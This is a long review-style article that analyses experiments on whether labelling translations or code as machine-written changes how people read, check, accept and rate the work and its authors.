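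Ferstler and colleagues' readers seem to have reasoned similarly. In 28 of 30 comparisons, they judged the version they preferred to be the human one, including all 11 in which they preferred the machine translation. If they had always attributed the version they liked less to the machine, they would have been right 19 times, slightly more often than they were. In one of the two exceptions, the reader preferred the human translation but attributed it to a machine because of its dashes. Readers had already guessed the source of each version separately before comparing them, so those guesses could have affected their preferences, even though the comparison form asked about preference before source.

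The errors people find when correcting a text can play the same role as these impressions of quality. Suppose that 100 reviewers check a text with eight errors, and that their beliefs about its source don't affect their work. Fifty are careful and find six errors each, and fifty are hurried and find two each. Because they have seen more mistakes, 40 of the careful reviewers decide that a machine wrote the text, compared with 20 of the hurried ones.

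| Belief | Careful reviewers | Hurried reviewers | Average errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 40 | 20 | 4.7 |
| Human | 10 | 30 | 3.0 |

Reviewers who believed a machine had done the translation found over 50% more errors. Careful reading led them both to find the errors and to suspect a machine, so the difference doesn't show that suspicion made them more careful. If reviewers regarded the errors as typical of people, the same process would make it look as if believing in a human translator helped them find errors.

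In Li and Daems's data, the student who took the machine-translated news text for human work did so because of the terminology error. Noticing an error led to the belief, so we can't conclude from the student's higher score that the belief led to noticing errors. The students also recorded their guesses, reasons and corrections in one document, which they saved at the end, so they could have revised a guess after working through the text.

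Medical researchers face this problem when they ask patients to guess whether they received a treatment or a placebo. Lensen, Afroz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching*, surveyed women in two trials of a procedure on the lining of the womb, intended to help them conceive. The trials found no evidence that it affected the chance of pregnancy. Some women first guessed at the end of the trial, when they knew whether they had conceived. Among them, 14 of the 58 who thought they had received the real procedure were pregnant (24%), compared with 1 of the 50 who thought they had received the placebo (2%). It is much more likely that women who had become pregnant concluded that they must have been treated than that believing in the treatment raised the chance of pregnancy about twelvefold. In the placebo group, 5 of 8 pregnant women guessed that they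 had received the real procedure, compared with 15 of 62 who weren't pregnant.

Lensen and colleagues also asked about half of the women to guess within the first two weeks, before the outcome could influence them. Translation researchers could similarly ask for a final guess after a quick first reading, before any correcting starts. That would stop later discoveries from changing the guess, but stronger readers might still guess differently from weaker ones. Assigning labels at random also deals with differences in skill, provided researchers compare everyone who received one label with everyone who received the other. Dropping the participants who didn't believe the label would bring back the same problem, because it again sorts people by belief.

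## Do programmers look at code differently when it is labelled as machine-written?

In the most careful experiment so far, programmers looked longer at code labelled as machine-written. It's less clear that they checked it more thoroughly, because no gaze measure is a reliable sign of thoroughness. An older and much smaller experiment suggests that the label also shifts their attention from the code to its tests.

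### What an eye tracker records

The eye trackers in these experiments sit near the screen and estimate, many times a second, where on it a person is looking. Khojah and colleagues' device did this 60 times a second. Software sorts the estimates into fixations (pauses) and saccades (the jumps between them). People take in most of what they read during fixations and very little during saccades.

Researchers choose the minimum length of a fixation. Khojah and colleagues used 200 milliseconds, but Smith, Wallace and colleagues (2025) used 80 in *Human Attention During Localization of Memory Bugs in C Programs*. Saccade lengths are measured in pixels, so they depend on the screen and the size of the text. Comparing two conditions within one experiment is therefore safer than comparing figures from different experiments.

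Total fixation time on a piece of code is the number of fixations multiplied by their average length. A higher total could mean that a reviewer covered more lines, reread them, or paused longer on each word. Researchers usually treat the total as a measure of attention and long individual fixations as a sign of difficult material.

Saccades are harder to interpret. Khojah and colleagues take short ones as a sign of close reading, but Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, predicted that people who distrust code search it less efficiently and make shorter saccades. If a machine label shortened saccades, Khojah's team would see greater care and Bertram's would see less efficient search. Su, Brasser and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Structure*, warn that the same eye movements can reflect different mental processes in different tasks. They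 cite studies in which expert programmers made longer saccades than novices, so long saccades need not mean poor reading.

### Thirty-two practitioners and seven pieces of code

Khojah and colleagues recruited their 32 practitioners from 20 organisations in two European countries. The practitioners had worked in the software industry for seven years on average. Each had up to ten minutes to review each of four pull requests. A pull request contained one new file, averaging 77 lines, and no tests. The researchers chose seven regions of the files to label, ranging from 2 to 25 lines. Some were complete functions and others were a few lines inside one.

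Every participant reviewed two files with labels and two without. The researchers varied which files had the labels and rotated the order, so that for each region 16 people saw the label and 16 didn't. This is a crossover design, so a slow reader adds time to both conditions and doesn't distort the comparison.

The researchers told participants to imagine a company that let programmers use CodeForgeAI, the invented tool, as long as they labelled the code it generated. This implied that a person had written the unlabelled code. The study therefore comes closer to comparing a machine label with a human label than experiments where one group hears nothing about the source.

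The statistical model allowed for differences between participants, between regions and between positions in the order. Its estimates are on a logarithmic scale, so an estimate of 0.33 means multiplying by e^0.33, or 1.39.

| Measure | Effect of label (log scale) | 95% interval | Equivalent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total fixation time | 0.33 | 0.09 to 0.56 | 39% longer (9% to 75% longer) |
| Saccade length | 0.01 | −0.07 to 0.10 | 1% longer (7% shorter to 11% longer) |

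The intervals are Bayesian, so if the statistical model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true effect lies inside them. Reviewers almost certainly looked longer at labelled code, but the increase could be slight or very large. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) report a difference in the same direction for code that a language model really had written. Students who knew its source had 254 seconds of fixation per task, compared with 207 for students who were told nothing (p = 0.050).

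The differences are modest when measured in seconds. One six-line region, which prepared data for a web request, took about 15 seconds to review, and the label added about 5. On a 25-line region the label added about 15 seconds, an increase of 60%. It made little or no difference on the simplest regions. One of these, a five-line function for converting temperatures, was nearly as long as the web-request code, but it followed the same pattern as the functions above it, so there was less to work out.

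Khojah and colleagues conclude that the extra time grows with the complexity of the code, which concerns them because current tools can generate entire files. They may be right, but seven regions are too few to establish this, and the estimates for individual regions are very imprecise. Even if the label lengthened every review by the same percentage, it would add more seconds to longer reviews. A 39% increase adds about 6 seconds to a 15-second review and about 10 to a 25-second one.

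Saccades, the eye's jumps from one point to another, averaged roughly 85 to 110 pixels with or without the label. In most regions of the code, the difference was 2 or 3 pixels. In the two shortest regions it was 20 to 25 pixels, about the width of a word, but saccades were longer with the label in one and shorter in the other. These larger differences are probably noise, because the two regions contain so little code.

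### What the reviewers said they did

In interviews after the session, 20 participants said they had judged all the code by the same criteria. One engineer with 12 years' experience had soon decided that "it's all code" and that it all needed careful review anyway.

The other 12 said they had looked for different things in the labelled code, and what they looked for depended on how much they trusted AI. Those with more trust expected the logic to be sound but the style to be poor, so they checked whether the code was readable and consistent with the rest of the project. Those with less trust expected the tool to have misunderstood its instructions, so they checked mainly whether the code did the right thing. One developer thought that tests and automatic checks would catch most human mistakes, but that generated code could pass them and still be logically wrong.

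If a label makes some reviewers focus on logic and others on style, it could change which faults each person finds without changing the average number found. An experiment that reports only a total would not show this.

A game developer explained why they stopped longer at complicated code. When a colleague writes something strangely complex, the developer said, there is probably a reason, because the colleague went to the trouble of writing it. The same complexity in an AI-written function just looks odd.

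Khojah and colleagues argue that even the participants who claimed to treat all code alike were unconsciously drawn to the labelled parts. The evidence for this is thin, because the 39% increase is an average across all 32 participants and the paper gives no separate estimate for the 20 who reported no change. Looking longer also wouldn't contradict what those 20 said, since a reviewer can apply the same criteria and take more time.

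The clearest individual example is a test manager who trusted AI over human programmers and said they paid little attention to labelled code unless they had time to spare. But they spent longer on the two labelled files than on the two unlabelled ones. These were different files, so the labelled ones may have needed more time anyway. The crossover design removes that problem only when researchers average over many participants.

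### The prompt as part of the label

The researchers included the prompt in a comment above the labelled code, mainly for realism, but it mattered more than they had expected. Of the 14 participants who used it, five treated it as a requirement the code had to meet, seven as documentation explaining the code, and two as both.

Eye movements differed between the two uses. People who treated the prompt as a requirement looked back and forth between it and the code to compare them. Those who treated it as documentation usually read it first and then moved on to the code. Some also reviewed the prompt itself. One developer said it was unclear and that AI tends to make things up when a prompt is unclear.

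The temperature function shows how a prompt could help a reviewer. Its prompt asked for a conversion from Celsius to kelvin, but the description inside the function said that it converted Celsius to Fahrenheit. With the prompt, the reviewer had one more statement of what the code was supposed to do, and so a better chance of noticing the mismatch. (The function's name also mentioned kelvin, so people without the label had a clue as well.)

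Comparing code with a specification takes time no matter who wrote the code. Reviewers might have looked back and forth in the same way if a colleague had left a one-line specification above a function. The totals include any extra time reviewers spent on the code because of the prompt, but probably not the time they spent reading the prompt itself, since the line counts for the regions seem to include only the code.

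The highlighting causes a similar difficulty. Su and colleagues cite an experiment by Park and colleagues in which background styling in a code editor changed where novices looked without significantly changing how well they understood the code. Khojah and colleagues' participants were more experienced, but a highlighted block would probably attract their attention too.

The 39% figure is therefore most useful to a team whose software also displays a prompt and highlighting. A plain statement that a machine wrote the code might have much less effect. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, tested 447 engineers at Microsoft by adding one sentence to the description of a code change, saying either that AI had assisted with it or that it hadn't. They detected no effect on the number of comments reviewers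 left. This is consistent with the eye-tracking result, because reviewers can look longer without commenting more. Some of the engineers may also have missed the sentence.

Researchers could isolate the effect of the stated source by showing a highlighted specification above every region of code and varying only whether the line above it names a colleague or a tool.

### Was it really the same scrutiny?

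Khojah and colleagues summarise their result as more time but the same scrutiny. They use "scrutiny" to mean thoroughness, which they measure by saccade length. Scrutiny increased in the broader sense of effort and care, which includes time. Their narrower claim depends on whether a more thorough review would have shortened the saccades.

Reviewers can read code more thoroughly without changing the average length of their saccades, the eye movements between fixations. Suppose a reviewer reads six lines of code with 40 fixations of a quarter of a second each, or ten seconds in total, and an average saccade of 100 pixels. If the reviewer then reads the lines again in the same way, fixation time doubles to 20 seconds, but the average saccade is still about 100 pixels. We would therefore expect more time and no change in saccade length from someone who read the code twice, which most people would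 call more thorough.

Long jumps can also be a sign of care. Many participants said that when they reached a call to another function, they went to that function to follow what the program would do. The experiment measured only saccades within each region, so it left out these jumps, which a careful reviewer might make more often.

Smith and colleagues' results let us compare gaze with success in finding bugs. Their 21 programmers, nearly all students, searched three large C programs for memory-handling bugs. They had a report of each bug's symptoms and up to 30 minutes to find the cause. Two of the researchers scored the answers from 1 to 5. A 4 meant that the programmer had come close, for example by finding the right function, and a 5 meant that they had found the right line.

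| Measure | Score 4–5 | Score 1–3 | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of fixations | 888 | 820 | 0.39 |
| Average fixation (ms) | 432 | 437 | 0.50 |
| Average distance between fixations (pixels) | 126 | 137 | 0.0004 |
| Fixations on words looked at more than once | 58.6% | 50.7% | 0.003 |

This gives Khojah and colleagues' measure some support, since successful programmers made jumps that were about 8% shorter. The interval in the labelling experiment just excludes a shortening of that size, though the comparison is rough because the tasks and displays differed. But successful programmers also reread more, which could account for their extra fixation time. Khojah and colleagues didn't analyse rereading.

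Smith and colleagues caution that some people did better than others throughout, so these differences may partly reflect skill. Rereading isn't a reliable sign of skill, though. *Correlates of Programmer Efficacy and Their Link to Experience* (2023) describes earlier research in which experts were less likely than novices to look at the same word again and more likely to skip words.

Programmers who gave a wrong answer had often looked at the faulty line, at least briefly, without recognising the fault. Successful programmers often returned to that line or spent longer on it. The extra time that reviewers take because of a label might therefore help, but only if they spend it on the faulty lines. Khojah and colleagues collected written comments and a decision on every file. Scoring these against the list of planted faults would test thoroughness more directly than measuring saccade length.

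The analysis also doesn't cover the code outside the seven regions. Reviewers have at most ten minutes per file, so spending longer on the highlighted lines may leave them less time for the rest. A label could therefore help them find faults in the generated code but make them miss faults in the human-written code around it.

### From the code to the tests

Bertram and colleagues ran their experiment before language models wrote much code. They used patches, or small fixes, from people and from an automated repair tool, which searches for a change to make faulty software pass its tests. Ten students each reviewed six patches for jFreeChart, a large Java project for drawing charts. Four were written by people and two by a repair tool. The researchers randomly attributed three of the six to a repair tool called jGenProg and three to a programmer called David Gilbert, regardless of their true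 source. The students had ten minutes per patch and could look through the whole project before accepting or rejecting it.

The paper describes Gilbert as invented, but jFreeChart's founder has the same name. Any student who knew this may have taken the human label as a sign of unusual expertise.

| Measure | Machine label | Human label | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches accepted | 60% | 52% | 0.7 |
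| Correct answers | 65% | 60% | 1 |
| Time per patch (seconds) | 348 | 350 | 0.7 |
| Number of fixations | 353 | 339 | 0.8 |
| Average fixation (ms) | 254 | 232 | 0.3 |
| Average saccade (pixels) | 102 | 104 | 0.6 |

None of these differences is significant, and with 30 reviews per label only very large ones would have been. The students did seem to divide their time differently, however. They looked more at the changed code and the code around it when the label named a person, and more at the tests when it named the repair tool.

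The students had good reason to turn to the tests at the time. A repair tool that searches for a patch that passes the tests may find one that does so without fixing the underlying problem, and a reviewer who knows this will want to see what the tests check. Bertram and colleagues also suggest that the students turned to the tests because they found the machine-labelled code harder to read. The students did rate those patches lower for readability and style (p = 0.008), but they rated them higher for overall quality (p = 0.003) and were more willing to give a critical task to the machine than to a person (p = 0.001).

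The statistical evidence for the shift in gaze is weak. For the overall difference in how students divided their attention, the paper reports F(1,5) = 2.149 and p < 0.05, but those figures give a p-value of about 0.20. If 5 should be the first degrees-of-freedom value, which would explain similar figures in a later paper that shares an author, p would be about 0.06. A separate test did find that students spent significantly more time on the relevant code when it was labelled as human-written, but this was one of several comparisons using data from ten people.

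Reviewers may turn to the tests whenever they want to be surer of a patch, not only when it is labelled as machine-written. In *An Eye for Trust* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2026), 37 students reviewed patches for the same project, labelled as high or low priority. The students looked more at the tests when the label was high priority and more at the code when it was low priority. They also fixated for longer on high-priority patches (271 seconds against 236, p = 0.03), but their answers weren't significantly more accurate (70% correct against 63%, p = 0.3).

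Yabesi and colleagues also varied the author's stated seniority, and the students looked more at the relevant code when it was labelled as a senior developer's. Bertram and colleagues' students did the same when the code was labelled as Gilbert's. According to Yabesi and colleagues, the supposed author also affected how people looked at code in Huang, Leach and colleagues' *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, where code was labelled as written by men, women or a machine.

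The two main experiments seem to disagree, since the machine label drew attention to the code in Khojah and colleagues' experiment and away from it in Bertram and colleagues'. But Khojah and colleagues gave their participants no tests, so they could only check further by looking at the code. With tests available, some of the extra 39% might have gone to them instead. Reviewers may also trust tests less now than they did in 2020. Bertram and colleagues' students could assume that people had written the tests for jFreeChart, whereas a reviewer today may suspect that the same model wrote both the code and its tests, which would make passing them weaker evidence that the code is right.

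## Do programmers catch more faults when told that a machine wrote the code?

Programmers may catch more faults when told that a machine wrote the code, but the evidence comes mainly from one small experiment. In it, programmers who knew that an AI tool had written some faulty code repaired 58% of its bugs, while those who knew nothing about its source repaired 45%. A much larger experiment detected no effect of the label on whether people accepted wrong code, but it could easily have missed an effect as large as the first experiment's. Other researchers cite a third experiment as evidence that reviewers are harder on machine-written code, but it didn't measure whether the reviewers caught faults.

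### Twelve bugs in generated code

The result in favour of disclosure comes from Tang and colleagues' conference paper, *Developer Behaviors in Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*. The study's 28 participants, mostly students, worked on three small Java projects: a puzzle about finding the path with the lowest total through a grid, a calculator, and a program for managing a zoo. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, had written parts of each project from prompts that the researchers worded to make it produce mistakes. The researchers scored repairs to nine pieces of Copilot's code, which contained 12 bugs in total.

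Some of the bugs were strange. Copilot was asked for code to create a lion from only its name, and it gave the lion feathers instead of fur and the wrong conservation status. In the path puzzle, it wrote the answers to the examples directly into the program instead of writing code to calculate them.

Participants had 20 minutes per project to check and repair the code. They could run the programs and use Copilot, but they couldn't browse the Internet. The researchers told 14 of them, chosen at random, that Copilot had written the code, and told the other 14 nothing about its source. Both groups saw the same files, including the comments that had served as Copilot's prompts. This avoids a problem with the eye-tracking experiment on the invented tool CodeForgeAI, where only the labelled code came with a prompt.

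On average, people in the informed group repaired 6.9 of the 12 bugs (57.7%) and people in the uninformed group repaired 5.4 (44.6%). The totals were 97 and 75 successful repairs, out of a possible 168 in each group. The informed group did better on eight bugs, equally well on three and worse on one.

Tang and colleagues report a p-value of 0.042 from a t-test but don't specify whether the test compared people, projects or bugs. The choice matters because one person's repairs aren't independent of each other. Treating every attempt as independent would give a p-value of about 0.016, so the researchers presumably did something more cautious. If they compared the 14 informed participants' averages with those of the other 14, their p-value implies a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, or two bugs, within each group, which is plausible. The 95% interval for the benefit would then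 run from about half a percentage point to 26 points.

The count of eight bugs against one comes from the same 28 people, so it isn't separate confirmation. If chance had put two or three unusually good programmers in the informed group, that group would have done better on most of the bugs.

The true benefit may also be smaller than 13 points. On the same assumptions, a difference must be almost 13 points to be significant in an experiment of this size. If knowing the source really added 6 points, the researchers could have found a significant result only if chance had at least doubled that difference.

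### What the uninformed group believed

Of the 14 participants who weren't told that a machine had written the code, 11 (79%) said afterwards that they hadn't realised it, although the researchers had given everyone a tutorial on Copilot at the start of the session. With so few people, the true share who wouldn't notice could be anywhere from about 49% to 95%. The interviewer asked whether they had realised that the code "was actually generated by LLM", which gave the answer away, so one or two of the three who said yes may have been speaking with hindsight.

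The quality of the code may have misled them. Across both groups, 11 of the 28 participants praised its style and readability, some calling it better than human code. It had descriptive variable names and plenty of comments. Participants found the mistakes odder than human ones, but most of the uninformed group evidently didn't take this as a sign that a machine had written the code.

Tang and colleagues suggest that people who aren't told a program's source may assume that a person wrote it. If so, their study comes close to comparing a machine label with a human label. Three participants recognised that a machine wrote the code without being told. If they worked as they would have after being told, the full effect would be nearer 17 points than 13, but this correction is small compared with the uncertainty in the original figure.

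Twenty of the 28 participants had never used Copilot, and a similar group would be hard to assemble now. Of the Microsoft engineers whom Butler and colleagues studied in late 2025, 97.8% used AI to write code. The label may also have less effect as it becomes common. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends showing reviewers how code was produced during review, but warns that they may stop noticing the label when nearly every change carries one.

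### More searching, or more help from Copilot?

The informed participants worked differently in several ways. The table gives averages per project.

| Measure | Informed | Uninformed | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses of search and code-tracing features | 4.6 | 2.8 | 0.078 |
| Copilot actions | 11.2 | 6.1 | 0.093 |
| Clipboard actions | 7.8 | 11.3 | 0.017 |
| Time reading the instructions (seconds) | 48.6 | 67.4 | 0.029 |
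| Time in saccades (seconds) | 2.3 | 1.7 | 0.076 |
| Average fixation (ms) | 493 | 438 | 0.090 |
| Self-rated effort | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.042 |

The tracing features take a programmer from a piece of code to where it is defined or used. Informed participants used them about 65% more often, and their eyes spent more time moving between points on the screen, which Tang and colleagues also interpret as searching. They also looked at the screen for longer in total and rated the work as more effortful.

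Four of the seven p-values in the table are between 0.05 and 0.10, which the paper calls partially significant. Tang and colleagues compared the groups on about two dozen measures of behaviour, gaze and workload. If the label had no effect, about two of these measures would have p-values below 0.10 by chance. They found more than that, but several of the measures overlap. Someone who looks at the screen for longer will tend to have more saccades, so the results aren't seven separate pieces of evidence.

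The paper probably describes one of its gaze ratios the wrong way round. Tang and colleagues conclude that informed participants paid more attention to the prompts, which appeared as comments in the code, because the ratio was 0.233 for the informed group and 0.179 for the other. They describe this ratio as time on code divided by time on comments. That would mean that people repairing programs looked at the comments more than four times as long as at the code, and that the informed group spent relatively less time on the comments. The conclusion makes sense if the ratio is really comments divided by code. Even then, the difference has a p-value of 0.093, and the ratio's correlation with repair success is only 0.10.

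Programmers who are told that a machine wrote the code have good reason to pay more attention to the prompts. Without the label, the prompts look like ordinary comments rather than requirements to check the code against. One participant said they had been "really confused" by the numbers written into the path puzzle and had thought the numbers must have some special meaning. Someone who knows that a machine wrote them may spend less time looking for a reason behind them.

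The informed group also used Copilot almost twice as much, which could explain the difference in repairs even if both groups checked the code in the same way. Across both groups, Copilot supplied an average of 363 characters per project, while participants typed 131. Hearing that Copilot had written the code may have reminded people that they could ask it for help.

To repair a fault, a person must notice it, work out its cause and write something better. The researchers counted only successful repairs. Suppose both groups noticed 70% of the faults, and the informed group fixed 82% of those while the uninformed group fixed 64%. The repair rates would then almost exactly match those in the experiment, but disclosure would have helped people repair the faults they noticed without helping them notice more.

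Willingness to start again may also have contributed to the result. Participants often deleted large parts of the generated code and wrote their own, and one threw out the calculator's whole layout. People may feel freer to do this with a machine's work than with a colleague's. Rewriting worked well here because every piece of code that the researchers scored was faulty. Rewriting sound code would waste time and could introduce new faults. Since the researchers had no sound code to score, the experiment can't show whether the informed group was better at telling good code from bad or just more willing to replace whatever it saw.

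### Accepting a wrong suggestion

In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues used both sound and faulty code to study a feature of code-review websites such as GitHub. When a reviewer comments on a proposed change, someone can reply with an exact replacement for the lines in question, which others can accept or reject with a single action. The researchers suspected that this convenience would encourage people to accept suggestions too easily, especially in complex code, which takes more effort to check.

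Each of the 385 participants judged one such suggestion, which was right or wrong, labelled as human or AI, and set in simple or complex code. If a label helps people catch faults, they should accept fewer wrong suggestions (over-compliance), but if it only makes them warier, they should also reject more right ones (under-compliance).

The label had no statistically supported effect on the decisions. Complex code led to significantly more over-compliance, but the researchers found no good evidence that the label had a larger effect there than in simple code.

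This null result is more informative than the one from the 47 translation students at Bologna, but the experiment could still have failed to detect a sizeable difference between the labels. Only participants who saw a wrong suggestion could miss a fault. If half of the 385 participants did, and half of those saw each label, the experiment compared two groups of about 96. If around half of each group accepted the wrong suggestion, the true difference between the labels would have to be about 20 percentage points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

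Even if two groups of 96 had exactly equal acceptance rates, the 95% interval for the difference would extend about 14 points in either direction. The 13-point benefit in Tang and colleagues' experiment falls just inside that range. If the AI label had really reduced over-compliance by 13 points, Singh and colleagues would have had somewhat less than an even chance of finding a significant effect. The two experiments therefore don't contradict each other, and both are compatible with a benefit of, say, 5 or 10 points.

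It is even harder to tell whether the label matters more in complex code. Dividing the participants again by complexity leaves about 48 in each group, and the test has to compare the label's effect in simple code with its effect in complex code. The two effects would have to differ by about 40 points for the experiment to detect the difference reliably. The experiment would probably have missed a benefit limited to complex code, which would be very useful to know about.

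The researchers would have more statistical power if they pooled right and wrong suggestions and measured how often people decided correctly, but pooling can hide the label's effect. For example, reviewers might accept 50% of wrong suggestions and reject 20% of right ones under the human label, but be more suspicious under the AI label and accept 40% of wrong suggestions and reject 30% of right ones. With equal numbers of right and wrong suggestions, they would decide correctly 65% of the time under both labels, even though the AI label led them to catch more faults and reject more good suggestions.

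Researchers who collect one decision per person would need about 390 people per label, all looking at wrong suggestions, to reliably detect a 10-point change in over-compliance, and almost 1,600 per label to detect a 5-point change. They would need fewer people if each one judged many suggestions, some right and some wrong, under both labels.

The complexity result shows that the experiment could detect some effects. With groups of this size, a difference has to be about 10 points or more to be significant, so complexity probably had a substantial effect. A team that wants to catch wrong suggestions has better evidence for keeping changes simple than for labelling them as machine-generated.

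### Rejecting a patch and catching a fault

Huang and colleagues found that students accepted slightly fewer patches when a machine was the stated author. Both Tang's and Butler's groups cite this as evidence of a bias against machine-written code. The experiment provides no evidence that students were also more likely to catch mistakes when told that a machine wrote the patch.

The 37 participants were computer science students at the University of Michigan, 26 of them undergraduates. Each lay in a brain scanner and reviewed 60 changes to open-source programs in C or C++, which affected fewer than three lines on average. Before each change, the students saw a picture of its supposed author (a man, a woman or a computer) for five seconds. They then had 25 seconds to read the change and accept or reject it. People had written all 60 changes, and the researchers had assigned the pictures at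 random.

| Stated author | Accepted | Average response time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 78.0% | 21.7 |
| Man | 79.7% | 21.7 |
| Woman | 84.4% | 20.8 |

The acceptance rates differed significantly across the three labels (p < 0.05), but mainly because students accepted more of the changes with a woman's picture. The gap between the machine and man labels was 1.7 percentage points, or one extra rejection in 60 patches. The paper reports no separate test for this pair, but the p-value is about 0.5 if its 1,722 decisions were divided equally among the labels, an assumption that reproduces its overall test result. Between the machine label and the two human labels combined, the gap is 4 points and the p-value is about 0.054. These calculations treat all the decisions as independent, but they came from only 36 people (one student didn't finish the scan), and allowing for that could change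 the p-values somewhat.

Differences between the patches may also account for some of the gap. Huang and colleagues made two versions of the experiment and labelled every patch with a different author in each. Each patch therefore had only two of the three labels, so 20 of the 60 patches never had the machine label, and a different 20 never had the man's. If the patches that never had the machine label happened to be a little better than the rest, students would have accepted fewer machine-labelled patches even if they had ignored the pictures.

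Students spent as long on patches attributed to a machine as on those attributed to men. The 25-second limit left little room for a difference, because the average response took 21.7 seconds. Thirty-six students reviewing 60 patches each should have produced 2,160 decisions, but the analysis includes about four-fifths of that number, so time may have run out on many of the others. Usable eye-tracking data from 24 students also showed no significant effect of the stated author on how long or how often they looked at the screen as a whole. The main analysis of the brain scans compared patches attributed to women and men, so it didn't test the effect of the machine label.

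After the scan, the researchers asked the students to compare the machine's changes with the human ones. Their answers included 23 remarks that the machine's were worse and eight that they were better. One student found the supposedly machine-written code more confusing and harder to read, although a person had written it. Huang and colleagues describe this as participants acknowledging a bias against machines, but the students were reporting what they thought was a real difference in quality. Only four of the 37 said they would take into account whether a person or a machine had made a change. The question may also have encouraged them to come up with a difference they hadn't noticed during the task.

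Even a large and certain drop in acceptance wouldn't show that the students caught more faults. A reviewer who rejects every patch catches every fault, but also rejects all the sound patches. To know whether an extra rejection is correct, researchers have to know whether the patch was faulty, and Huang and colleagues didn't score this. They took 40 of the patches from changes recently committed to popular projects, so most were presumably sound. If so, any extra rejections would mostly have been false alarms.

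A label can also change a decision after the reviewer has finished checking. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, analysed the choices of 79 master's students and 14 professionals. For each of four real security flaws, such as an image file that could send a program into an endless loop, participants chose the better of two patches. The researchers then told them that a person had written one patch and a language model the other, although language models had written both, and let them choose again. Some groups were told that the human patch was the one they had chosen, and others that it was the one they had rejected, so the researchers could see whether either label led people to switch.

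Most participants ignored the label, but some appeared to switch to the patch labelled as human, and a few gave the label as their reason. Both patches passed tests that the original code failed, and the researchers had checked by hand that each fixed the flaw without changing the program's intended behaviour. Participants who switched away from the supposed machine patch therefore hadn't caught a fault.

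### How the tasks differ

The three main experiments gave people such different jobs that the label could have worked differently in each.

| | Tang | Singh | Huang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Repair generated code | Accept or reject one suggestion | Accept or reject a whole patch |
| Comparison | Machine label, or none | AI or human label | Machine, man or woman |
| Faulty work | Every scored piece | Some suggestions | Unknown |
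| Can missed faults be counted? | Yes, as failed repairs | Yes | No |
| Can false alarms be counted? | No | Yes | No |

Tang and colleagues' participants knew that their job included fixing the code, so both groups had reason to expect faults. If a label works by making people suspicious, it should have made little difference here. Their result makes more sense if knowing the source helped people decide which kinds of fault to look for or how to handle the ones they found. One participant said they would check a model's logic closely but trust it with repetitive code. That approach may have suited the Copilot of the time, but it could mislead someone checking a newer model with different weaknesses.

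Someone judging a single suggestion may not expect a fault, because the suggestion is offered as the solution to a problem that a reviewer has already noticed. A machine label could help just by prompting people to ask whether the solution is right. But they also have less code to search, and the easiest way to act on a vague doubt is to reject the suggestion. The label could therefore lead people to reject more good suggestions as well as more faulty ones, which is why the separate rates of over-compliance and under-compliance matter.

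Huang and colleagues' students had even fewer options than Tang and colleagues' participants, who could respond to a doubt by tracing a variable, running the program or asking Copilot. The students were in a scanner with 25 seconds and two buttons, so they could show any distrust of machines only by rejecting the code. The scanner experiment is therefore a reasonable test of first impressions, but a poor guide to what a reviewer would do with more time and a working copy of the program.

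Ordinary code review falls between these tasks. The reviewer doesn't know whether the change contains a fault and can usually run the code, but the author normally makes any repairs. The earlier experiment with ten students and the chart-drawing program jFreeChart was closer to ordinary review, but it was too small to settle whether the label helped the students reach the right decision.

Butler and colleagues collected data that could provide a better test. Their 447 engineers reviewed four pieces of code, three of which contained a total of eight seeded errors, but the researchers only counted comments under each label and didn't score which errors the comments identified. Matching comments to errors would show how often the engineers caught a fault in over 3,500 chances, about half of them under the AI label. Comments on the piece without seeded errors would give some indication of false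 alarms. Commenting was optional in more than half of the reviews, so some engineers may have noticed errors without mentioning them. But because the researchers assigned the labels at random, this would affect the comparison only if the label changed people's willingness to comment.

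## Does the label change ratings of the work and its author?

Programmers who hear that a colleague used AI sometimes rate the colleague as less competent but rate the code the same. In the main experiment that found this, the penalty came from reviewers who didn't use AI. A later experiment at Microsoft, where nearly every participant used AI, detected no penalty. When a translation is labelled as machine-generated, there is no human translator to judge, and people have rated the text itself lower.

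### The same code from a less competent author

A large Chinese technology company installed an AI coding assistant on every engineer's computer, but after a year of promotion, only 41% of its 28,698 engineers had ever used it. Phyliss Jia Gai, Jiayi Hou and Yanping Tu studied the company and, in a 2025 paper, tested whether using AI makes an engineer look less able, which would give engineers a reason to avoid it.

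*Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,026 participants saw identical Python code and were told that an engineer had written it either with or without AI. The experiment also varied whether the engineer was a man or a woman. On an 11-point scale, the average competence rating was 6.80 without AI and 6.18 with it, a drop of 9%, or 0.31 standard deviations.

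The code's average ratings were 7.02 and 6.90, which did not differ significantly (p = 0.265). Judging from these figures, the label changed the code's rating by at most a third of a point, while the 95% interval for the drop in competence ratings is about 0.4 to 0.9 points. So the label affected the author's rating more than the code's. Press coverage has sometimes confused the two. For example, LeadDev's *Are you paying the AI competence penalty?* (2025) presents the 9% as a drop in the code's rating.

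### Why an author can lose credit for good code

Rating the author lower for the same code isn't necessarily prejudice. Tamay Besiroglu, who runs the AI company Mechanize, told LeadDev that he would think more highly of a colleague who produced an elegant proof unaided than of one who used a model, "since almost anyone can do that".

Suppose, for example, that half of all programmers are strong and half are weak. Working alone, 80% of the strong ones and 40% of the weak ones could write a certain piece of code. With AI, 90% of the strong ones and 80% of the weak ones could. A reviewer who sees the code and knows that its author worked alone should put the chance that the author is strong at 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or 67%. If the reviewer knows that the author used AI, the chance is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or 53%. The reviewer therefore learns less about the author's ability from equally good code when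 the author used AI.

Gai and colleagues' participants seem to have given the tool much of the credit. They attributed only 40% of the work to a male engineer and 35% to a female engineer when they believed the engineer had used AI.

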